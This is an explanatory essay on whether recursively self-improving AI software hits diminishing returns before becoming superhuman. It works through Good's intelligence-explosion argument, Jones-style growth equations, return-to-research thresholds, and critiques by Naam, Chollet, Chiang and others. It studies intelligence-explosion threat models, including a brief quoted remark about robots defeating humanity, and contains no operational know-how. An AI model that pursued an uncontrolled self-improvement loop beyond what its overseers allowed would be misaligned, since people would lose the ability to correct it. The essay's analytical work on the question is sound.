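# Whether Self-Improving AI Software Runs into Diminishing Returns Before It Becomes Superhuman

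## The claim that AI software could improve itself without limit

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. AI companies already use their models to write code for new models and to run some of the experiments behind them. Some researchers expect the process to compound until software far exceeds human ability, perhaps without new hardware. Others expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, so that progress slows long before then. The idea is much older than the systems that could test it. Yampolskiy (2015) wrote in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have dreamed of software that improves itself since the field began.

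### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic statement of this claim in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

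Good's argument does support a first step. If people managed to build a machine that is a better designer than they are, that machine can plausibly build one at least slightly better than itself, and its successor can do the same. But the improvements can continue forever without passing a fixed limit. If the original machine scores 1 and the successive gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, no machine in the series ever reaches 2. Good's conclusion needs a premise he didn't state, that a better designer always finds a *sufficiently* better design.

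J. S. Hall, writing on self-improving programs, considered a case in which humans are intelligent enough to create, in time, an AI equal to a human. That AI could then create another at the same level, but it doesn't follow that either the humans or the AI could keep improving themselves without limit.

The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes it alongside some thirty other formulations in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If the thesis is true, the gains don't shrink and Good's conclusion is much more plausible. But the thesis is a claim about how hard intelligence is to improve, and no definition of an ultraintelligent machine can settle it. Economists have since raised the same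 objection in their own terms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that Good's explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of something it needs.

### One term, several meanings

Good didn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with popularising it in works of 2001 and 2008, and think he plausibly coined it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote of "recursive self-enhancement" and took as his default scenario a single "seed" AI, designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent very quickly. According to a summary on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, his blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) argued that a process that is good at improving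 other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (his word for a sudden explosion) once turned on itself, with almost no chance of anything that looks like progress on a human scale. So even the best-known advocate of the explosion thought that self-improvement could naturally stall.

Writers now use the term in at least three senses, which two of the economists behind the 2026 paper distinguish in a note on it. Both work at METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Others use it only for runaway growth, meaning growth faster than exponential. According to Cunningham, Clark also distinguishes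 a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate.

People can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, depending on how they define it. In the loosest sense, it began years ago, and much the same was true of most earlier technologies. Full automation of AI research doesn't imply runaway growth, because a laboratory with no humans could keep improving its models but do so a little more slowly each year. Progress could also accelerate before research is fully automated.

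The terminology in the research literature is also loose. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complain that labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" group together fundamentally different ambitions. The same label can cover both a chatbot that revises its own draft answer and a system that conducts AI research.

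*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses the term very broadly, to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where they do none, and gains that explode as well as gains that soon fizzle out. This definition doesn't assume the disputed part, which has to be argued for separately. Cunningham and colleagues call the disputed part self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even though no outside input, such as the number of human researchers or the stock of chips, is growing. In the opposite case, fizzling out, progress continues but its growth rate falls once those outside inputs stop growing.

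### How developers make a language model, and what counts as better software

Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers make them in two stages. The first, pretraining, starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error (the "loss"). The pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

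Post-training turns it into one. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often mark the attempts without human help, by checking the answer or running the code against tests.

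Both stages use computing power, and researchers measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An algorithmic improvement is a change of method that gets more out of those operations, such as a different network layout, a better rule for adjusting the weights, or a better choice of training tasks. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 chips for a month to train a model to a certain test score, and after a change of method needs only 500 of the same chips for a month. The required compute has halved, so algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of that requirement, has doubled. If the laboratory uses all 1,000 chips with the new method, it gets a result that would have taken 2,000 with the old one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

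The gains can be large. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They add that a fuller measure would also include what models can do in practice and how the savings from some methods vary with the scale of training.

It makes sense to count efficiency and hardware separately because more hardware requires factories, power stations and a great deal of money, all of which take time however capable the software is, while a laboratory can use a better training method on the chips it already has. The dramatic version of the claim is about improving software alone, with the hardware stock held fixed, so counting the two together would credit self-improvement with progress that came from buying more hardware. The separation isn't perfect, though,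 because algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever larger amounts of compute. How it would proceed on a fixed stock of chips is therefore partly guesswork.

The debate also relies on the concept of elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more researchers yields 0.6 per cent more improvements a year, the elasticity is 0.6. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a one per cent gain in efficiency raises AI capability by 0.8 per cent, and a one per cent gain in capability raises the pace of new improvements by 0.5 per cent. A one per cent gain in efficiency then raises the pace of new improvements by 0.4 per cent. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a low one at any step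 can make the whole loop weak. The growth equation determines how strong the loop must be for growth to sustain itself.

### Editing oneself and building a successor

The phrase "self-improvement" suggests a program that rewrites its own source code, which was roughly the idea behind seed AI. Language models don't fit this idea well, because most of their abilities are stored in billions of weights that no programmer wrote and nobody can read like code. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI, neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves because they weren't designed with self-improvement in mind.

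The loop can also work without a model editing itself, because a model can write the training code, prepare the data or run the experiments for a different model that then replaces it. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls this the "easy" version, in which AI researchers take over from human ones and develop other, better AI. In its "hard" version, an AI changes its own structure but keeps the same memories and goals, as if a language model could do so while replacing one kind of internal component with another. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Clark's description of the situation in October 2025: "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". This is an incomplete case of the easy version.

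A program that edits its own code might test a change in seconds, but a successor needs a training run, which takes chips and time. Someone or something also has to judge whether the successor is better.

In Good's argument, the ability that improves must also be the one that does the improving. Scientific American illustrates his idea with AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing millions of games against itself. It beat earlier versions that had already defeated the best human players. Its play was superhuman, and it improved in a loop, because a stronger player supplies stronger games to learn from. But playing Go well gave the program no skill at designing Go programs. A system could also become superhuman at AI research, or at the parts of it that a computer can score, while remaining ordinary at much other intellectual work.

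### Ways the process could stop short

People who say that self-improving AI will run into diminishing returns can mean quite different things, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

The most familiar worry is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Ord notes that economists call this the fishing-out effect. It is a case of diminishing returns, where each extra unit of effort yields less than the one before. Diminishing returns don't necessarily make progress stall, because in a feedback loop the effort grows too. In a hypothetical example, a group of AI systems needs a year to double algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling lets the group do twice as much research on the same chips. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the last, returns are diminishing, but the second doubling still takes only nine months and the third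 less than seven. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven.

A complexity wall is the claim that, at least from some point on, reality resembles the threefold case, in which each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder by more than it raises the ability to find it. People can therefore all accept diminishing returns and still disagree about whether there is a wall. The word "wall" is also slightly misleading, because doublings would continue beyond it, each taking longer than the last.

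A shortage of some other input is a different problem, and greater intelligence may not solve it. Cunningham and colleagues consider several inputs that could run short: human researchers, if AI lacks the judgement for part of the job; computing power to train models, run the AI researchers or test their ideas; and good data. A shortage slows progress less when other inputs can replace the scarce one. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them nearly free. The run still costs about half as much as before, and improving the cheap step further saves almost nothing. Progress would then come as a "growth spurt", fast at first and then stalled until AI can help with the other step too.

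Each cycle of self-improvement also takes time, because someone has to train and deploy the new system before it can contribute. Ord calls this interval the generation time and argues that growth cannot approach infinity at a definite date unless the interval shrinks towards zero. Slow cycles would still allow very rapid improvement, but they limit how fast it can go, even with better ideas.

Finally, there may be a ceiling, a level that no method can exceed. Some components certainly have one. If the low-level code that drives a chip already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, its efficiency can at most double. Progress could still be easy all the way to the ceiling, and knowing that a ceiling exists settles little without an estimate of its height. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in literally infinite growth, and notes that a process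 which levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point would still have been an explosion by any ordinary standard. "Without limit" is therefore best read as "far beyond the human level".

Three questions bear on whether AI software gets that far. Does the difficulty of improving AI grow faster than AI's ability to improve it? If not, are there enough chips, data and time for the self-improvement to continue? And what evidence do the history of better algorithms and the results from programs built to improve themselves provide?

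## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it dies out

Most recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe economic growth. In these models, two exponents in the equation determine whether AI's ability to improve itself grows faster than the difficulty of improving it.

### Human researchers alone

The equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

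Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the number of researchers. The constant δ, which measures how productive each researcher is, affects how fast A grows but not whether that growth speeds up or slows down.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work and having to coordinate, which usually means that twice as many achieve less than twice as much. Doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 41% faster if λ is 0.5.

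The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. With any value above 0, that percentage shrinks as A rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each discovery can be made only once, so the next gain of the same size takes more work.

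Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β. If the number of human researchers is constant, only A changes. Because A is in the denominator, the growth rate falls toward zero as A rises, for any β above 0. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before, or 1.74 times as long if β is 0.8.

Technology has nevertheless grown fairly steadily for a long time. Jones argued that this was because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers. If the research workforce keeps doubling at regular intervals, A eventually doubles λ/β times for each doubling of the workforce. This ratio is the return to research, r. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

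The usual evidence for Jones's theory is that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. A forum post, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, argues that this doesn't rule out other theories, because firms may replace a product that has become too hard to improve with a new one that has more room to improve. Each product could then get harder to improve while innovation as a whole doesn't. If AI research worked like this, using a β measured on one type of system would give too pessimistic an estimate for the whole field.

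### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better AI systems then amount to a larger research workforce, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. To put this into Jones's equation, let K be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If A is the amount of research that each unit of computing power yields, the total labour is L = K × A. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Ord substitutes this into the equation, which becomes:

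dA/dt = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With K fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). A gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by adding researchers (the λ) and lowers it by making the next idea harder to find (the β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero, and if r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold and uses researcher Ajeya Cotra's labels, "foom" for r above 1 and "fizzle" for r below 1.

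The symbol r is easy to misread in this literature. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while Eth and Davidson use it for the ratio λ/β. Both versions cross 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere their values usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and Eth and Davidson's is 2.

The earlier example of AI systems whose doublings get harder is consistent with this threshold. With λ at 1, r is about 0.63 if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, and about 1.71 if it takes 50% more. r equals 1, the dividing line, when each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last.

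All of this depends on the strong assumption that L = K × A, which treats many mediocre researchers as a perfect substitute for an excellent one. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and I think most readers would agree.

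Ord thinks the simplification errs in the other direction, because the equation only covers AI becoming cheaper to run, and AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. He therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound. The two views are compatible, because Ord's applies once AI can do the research as well as a human, while Tadepalli is concerned with the time before that, when extra copies can't help with tasks AI still can't do.

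There are two smaller problems. First, algorithmic efficiency normally refers to the computing power needed to *train* a model, but the size of the AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to *run* one. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at roughly similar rates, though most historical data are about training. Second, Epoch AI warns that progress may depend on experiments whose computing needs don't fall much as software improves. If so, the equation makes acceleration look more likely than it is.

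### How long ten doublings take

Suppose AI has just taken over the research, the stock of chips is fixed, λ is 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| β | r = λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 35 months |
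| 1 | 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 times | 28.5 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, including the one where growth accelerates, so diminishing returns alone don't stop progress. Even the loop that fizzles out achieves the thousandfold gain in a little over twelve years. A fixed staff of human researchers who started at the same pace would need about 172 years, even with the more favourable β of 0.8. A loop that fizzles out can therefore still take software far beyond its starting efficiency, though how much more capable a thousandfold gain would make AI is a separate question.

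The two loops are also hard to tell apart at first, though much later they differ enormously. The second doubling takes 5.2 months in the accelerating case and 7.1 months in the fizzling one, a difference that could easily be due to luck or measurement error. Taken literally, the equation with β at 0.8 predicts infinitely many doublings within about 46 months, which can't happen if each cycle of improvement takes some minimum time.

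Only the ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, but their sizes affect how strongly it accelerates. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, but the accelerating loop then needs about 45 months for ten doublings instead of 35, and the fizzling loop needs about 91 instead of 148. When researchers duplicate a lot of work, a larger workforce helps less, and in these examples both loops stay closer to a constant pace.

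The starting speed matters too, and r doesn't determine it. Eth and Davidson expect automation to supply the equivalent of millions of top researchers soon after AI can do the whole job. As a rough estimate, they suggest this could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. In their fizzling example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They very roughly compare this to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. Software in a fizzling loop that starts this fast would improve far more in its first year than software in the table's accelerating loop, which completes only a little over two doublings.

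The fact that the fizzling loop never stops is only limited reason for comfort or alarm, because it follows from the form of the equation, in which difficulty rises as a fixed power of A. Ord notes that diminishing returns of this form can never completely halt growth, and that other equations, which are just as easy to write down, level off at a ceiling.

### When AI does only part of the research

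Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that doesn't require AI to do everything. In their model, a one per cent gain in efficiency affects the pace of new improvements by two routes. The direct route, which they call self-feedback, is that past discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find. The other route is the loop through AI capabilities, whose strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Because both routes operate at once, their strengths add up, and acceleration sustains itself if:

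self-feedback + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the pace of improvement divided by A. If A rises by one per cent, the pace must rise by more than one per cent for the growth rate to increase.

The fully automated Jones model is a special case in which self-feedback is 1−β and the route through AI labour has a strength of λ. These sum to 1+λ−β, the same exponent as before. If humans still do much of the work, the route through capabilities might have a strength of only 0.4, as in the earlier example of multiplied elasticities. With β at 0.8, self-feedback adds 0.2, for a total of 0.6, well below the threshold. The same β produced acceleration in the table, where AI did all the research.

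This means an r above 1 isn't enough while AI contributes only part of the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition so that r is multiplied by the percentage increase in total research effort from a 1% gain in efficiency, and the product must exceed 1. If that increase is 0.4%, r has to be above 2.5. Historical estimates of r, which fall on both sides of 1, therefore can't show whether the feedback loop will speed up without a measure of how much AI adds to research.

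Tadepalli looks more closely at partial automation. He divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can do. Progress in AI can help in two ways: by increasing the amount of work that each chip does on the automated tasks (efficiency), and by shrinking the share of tasks that need humans (capability). A self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these:

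λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

In this version, A is the general level of AI technology. A one per cent rise in A increases the research done per unit of computing power by η per cent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ per cent. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another.

If efficiency improves fast enough but the share of tasks AI can do does not, the tasks that still need humans limit research capacity. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed 100 times what the human staff could do alone. Raising the automated share to 95% lifts the limit to 400 times. So the limit can rise quickly, but only if AI keeps learning to do new tasks.

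If capability alone improves fast enough, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the supply of AI labour grows too slowly. The loop then dies out for much the same reason that progress does with a fixed human staff. Fast progress on one condition can't make up for slow progress on the other.

In Tadepalli's model, growth can accelerate forever even though AI never automates every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. This is also evidence against the common objection that any task left to humans must eventually stop the acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model of several connected research sectors.

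The model also includes loops outside software, such as higher economic output that pays for more research. These loops make acceleration easier than it is on a fixed stock of chips. Hardware growth can also sustain progress, even if the hardware grows for unrelated reasons. In the fully automated Jones model with λ at 1 and β at 1.25, growth dies out if computing power is fixed. But if the computing power that runs the AI researchers doubles every four years, efficiency eventually doubles every year. This is fast progress, but it isn't self-sustaining acceleration because it depends on a steady supply of new chips.

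### Why the answer can change

The examples so far keep λ and β constant, but we have no good reason to expect the real values to stay the same. Eth and Davidson argue that r must eventually fall, because it would be 0 at the physical limit of what software can do on given hardware, where further research would achieve nothing. They see no reason to think that this limit is only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all of AI research. If it is far above that level, r could stay above 1 for a long time before the loop starts to slow.

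The link between efficiency and AI's contribution can also weaken much earlier. In the earlier example of a training run with two equally costly steps, a 1% improvement in the step AI can help with initially makes the whole run about 0.5% more efficient. Once that step is nine times as efficient, it makes up only a tenth of the total cost, and another 1% improvement makes the run only 0.1% more efficient. A loop that easily passed the threshold at first may now be far below it, even though AI is still just as good at improving that step.

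Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but they think it is getting stronger. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The early models were almost useless to researchers, so making them somewhat better made almost no difference to research. A loop that can't sustain itself today could therefore become self-sustaining a few model generations later, and then stop being so when another part of the work becomes the bottleneck.

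## The argument that intelligence becomes exponentially harder to improve

The growth equation works with any rate of rising difficulty. Several well-known critics of the intelligence explosion think difficulty actually rises so fast that no machine could keep up. Most of them wrote before language models could do useful programming, so they argued from brains, chemistry and companies and said little about AI laboratories.

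### The complexity brake

In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. Their central idea is the "complexity brake", which holds that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their description of how evolution has shaped every structure in the brain over millions of years to do a particular job. Allen and Greaves contrast this with a computer's billions of identical transistors.

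AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* shows how Allen gets from this idea to a forecast. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software could come from a detailed science of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. For the science of the brain to be detailed enough by 2045, scientific progress would have to speed up massively, which Allen thought unlikely.

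In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book without engaging with its arguments. He gave a fuller answer in a later book, which the science writer Matt Ridley summarises and finds persuasive. He argues that the part of the genome that specifies the brain holds only about 25 million bytes of information, and that the brain repeats some basic pattern-recognising circuits perhaps 300 million times. The genome is too small to hold separate instructions for every connection.

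Kurzweil's reply shows that the brain has a shorter description than Allen and Greaves implied. But a short description can still take an enormous amount of work to find or use. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at those 25 million bytes. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) formally distinguishes the length of a description from the work involved. An output has low algorithmic complexity if a short program produces it, and high computational depth if producing it from a description close to the shortest takes a lot of work.

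Meanwhile, AI companies took the third route and built from scratch, training large neural networks without a detailed theory of the brain or much understanding of what the trained weights do. So the complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it didn't stop AI. A broader version of the idea, that each advance in AI needs more specialised knowledge than the last, could still be true. This is the fishing-out effect again, and the essay doesn't measure its strength.

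### Naam's curves

The novelist Ramez Naam makes a more quantitative argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, using computational chemistry as his example. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Exact simulation is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest and crudest approximations, the computation grows with the square of the system's size, so a system twice as large takes four times the computation.

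Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking as the total approached double the first AI's intelligence. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes an earlier version of the essay, in which the AI could produce a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That result was strange, since less intelligent designers had just built the AI, and Naam corrected it.

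In a follow-up post, Naam presented curves that a reader, Paul Baumbart, had drawn for different assumptions about how difficulty grows. In these curves, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and an entity with intelligence 1 is assumed to be able to create one with intelligence 2. Naam reported that the curve leveled off for almost any difficulty that grew faster than linearly.

Suppose creating a mind of intelligence J takes J² units of work, and each generation does work in proportion to its own intelligence. If a mind at level 1 can create one at level 2, then each mind can do four units of work per unit of intelligence, so a mind at level I can create one at level J where J² = 4I. The levels run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, but they can't pass 4, because a mind at level 4 can do only enough work to create another at the same level. The middle column of this table applies the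 same method to other difficulty curves.

| Work needed to create intelligence I | Successive generations if each starts from nothing | Growth if each builds on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1, 2, 4, 8, without limit | exponential |
| I² | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, approaching 4 | linear |
| I³ | 1, 2, 2.52, 2.72, approaching 2.83 | as the square root of time |
| e^I | 1, 2, 2.69, 2.99, approaching 3.15 | roughly as the logarithm of time |

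The ceilings depend on the odd assumption that every generation gets the same amount of time and has to redo all of its predecessors' work. Real developers keep the code, the data and the lessons from failed experiments. The right-hand column shows what happens if each AI has to do only the work needed for the *next* gain. In the I² case, an extra unit of intelligence takes about 2I units of work, and the AI's output is also proportional to I, so intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Naam is right that there is no explosion in this case, but there is no ceiling either.

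A deeper problem is that the analogy doesn't justify the exponent. In chemistry, N measures the size of the system that chemists want to simulate. In Naam's curves, intelligence is the ability to do AI research, and nobody has shown that this ability behaves like a number of particles. The analogy illustrates how steeply rising difficulty could stop an explosion, but it's very weak evidence that difficulty actually rises that steeply.

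Naam's better evidence is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This feedback loop has run for decades, and the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. Naam concludes that a self-improving organisation of superhuman ability already exists and hasn't caused an intelligence explosion.

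The usual reply is that Intel's loop leaves out the most important part, because the engineers' brains didn't get any better. Ord describes a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If chip speed first doubles in two years, the faster researchers need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. Ord adds that chip progress has needed ever more labour and capital, which the toy model ignores. Neither Intel's history nor the toy model can therefore show what would happen if better chips also meant better engineers.

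In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, another novelist, William Hertling (2014), compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which combines factors whose values nobody knows precisely. That description seems to fit both sides' numbers.

### What computational complexity theory can settle

Naam also appeals to computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. His example is the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list. Twenty cities allow about 61 quadrillion routes, and adding one more city multiplies that number by twenty.

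Clever methods avoid checking every route, but the problem is "NP-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with every unit added to its size, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle a problem only about ten units larger. If designing a mind were like this, an AI that became a thousand times better at research could design a mind only slightly better than it could before.

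Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replies that these results are about guaranteed, exactly optimal answers in the worst case. Practical problems rarely require any of that. Programmers have found the optimal route for a real set of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company doesn't need to close that last fraction of a per cent, which can take a huge amount of computation.

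Training a neural network is also on Gwern's list of problems that are intractable in theory. Developers train networks anyway, because weights can work well without being the best possible. Chess and Go are hard in the same theoretical sense, and computers play both at a superhuman level.

Complexity theory also puts the same limits on humans and machines. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not an efficient way to solve NP-hard problems.

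Good shortcuts exist for NP-hard problems such as planning routes, so NP-hardness doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. That doesn't make an explosion likely, because there may not be equally good shortcuts for designing minds. Gwern also replies that an AI could overcome rising difficulty by using thousands or millions of times more computing power, but software improving on a fixed stock of chips can't do this. The relevant quantity is how much computation a useful improvement to AI typically takes, which researchers have to measure because it can't be derived from a theorem.

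### Whether one mind can improve itself

In his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", the machine-learning researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and that a brain is useful only with a suitable body, environment and culture. He thought most of what makes people capable is in their civilisation's books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve very much. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because it produces knowledge and instruments that help with more science. In his view, scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and the money spent have grown exponentially.

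Yudkowsky published a reply the same year. He agreed that no mind can do well in every conceivable universe, but argued that we only need minds that do well in this one, which has a lot of regular structure to exploit. His more important objection was that Chollet's reasoning would also have ruled out human achievements such as reaching the Moon. Chimpanzees, too, have brains that suit a particular body and environment, so someone who reasoned like Chollet a few million years ago would have concluded that no ape could pull far ahead of the others by having a better brain.

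I find this persuasive against the claim that surroundings tightly limit intelligence. It's less persuasive against Chollet's point that in science, even a very productive feedback loop can need exponentially growing effort to keep the same pace. Yudkowsky's side can answer that the effort came from people whose brains stayed the same, as at Intel. But Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree about how much it would help to have smarter researchers.

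The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", published in the *New Yorker* in 2021. He observed that being intelligent doesn't enable people to make themselves more intelligent, and that we have no example of anyone doing so. He gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. If a compiler produces fast code but is itself slow, you can run it on its own code to get a fast version. Repeating this achieves nothing, because the fast version produces the same output as the slow one. Any further improvement requires a new idea about compiling.

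The compiler is a good counterexample to the assumption that applying a system to itself always leads to more self-improvement. But an AI that does research would be useful because it can have new ideas, and a compiler can't have new ideas about compiling.

Chiang accepts that human civilisation as a whole improves itself recursively, since each generation inherits better tools for thinking. He doubts that one machine as intelligent as a person could do the work of a civilisation. This seems right, but it matters much less if a company can run a very large number of copies that share their results, as Eth and Davidson expect. The dispute is then partly about how well those copies would work together as researchers.

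### Chalmers, evolution and Thorstad

The idea of a complexity wall contradicts Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He defended the thesis in 2010 by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference between them is small on any broad scale of minds, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing of comparable importance. Chalmers thought a 10% increase in intelligence might even lead to a next increase of more than 10%.

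The proportionality thesis only has to hold until AI is far more intelligent than humans, because Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a later reply to 26 commentaries, defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to that level. But the Turing comparison is weak support even for this limited claim. It picks out a great success in hindsight, and Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing had yet to be discovered. An equally gifted person today might have to work much harder for a smaller result.

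In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper about the returns on using intelligence to produce more intelligence, Yudkowsky looked for better evidence in human evolution. Nobody can observe an AI at many levels of intelligence up to the superhuman, but evolution produced a series of increasingly intelligent apes. Human brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only some millions of years ago. Natural selection is slow and has no foresight, and it didn't have exponentially more time or animals to work with as our ancestors became more intelligent. If each cognitive gain had been far harder to achieve than the last, brain improvement should have slowed drastically at some point between early apes and humans. Yudkowsky saw no sign of this, and inferred that the returns on better brains didn't fall steeply over that range.

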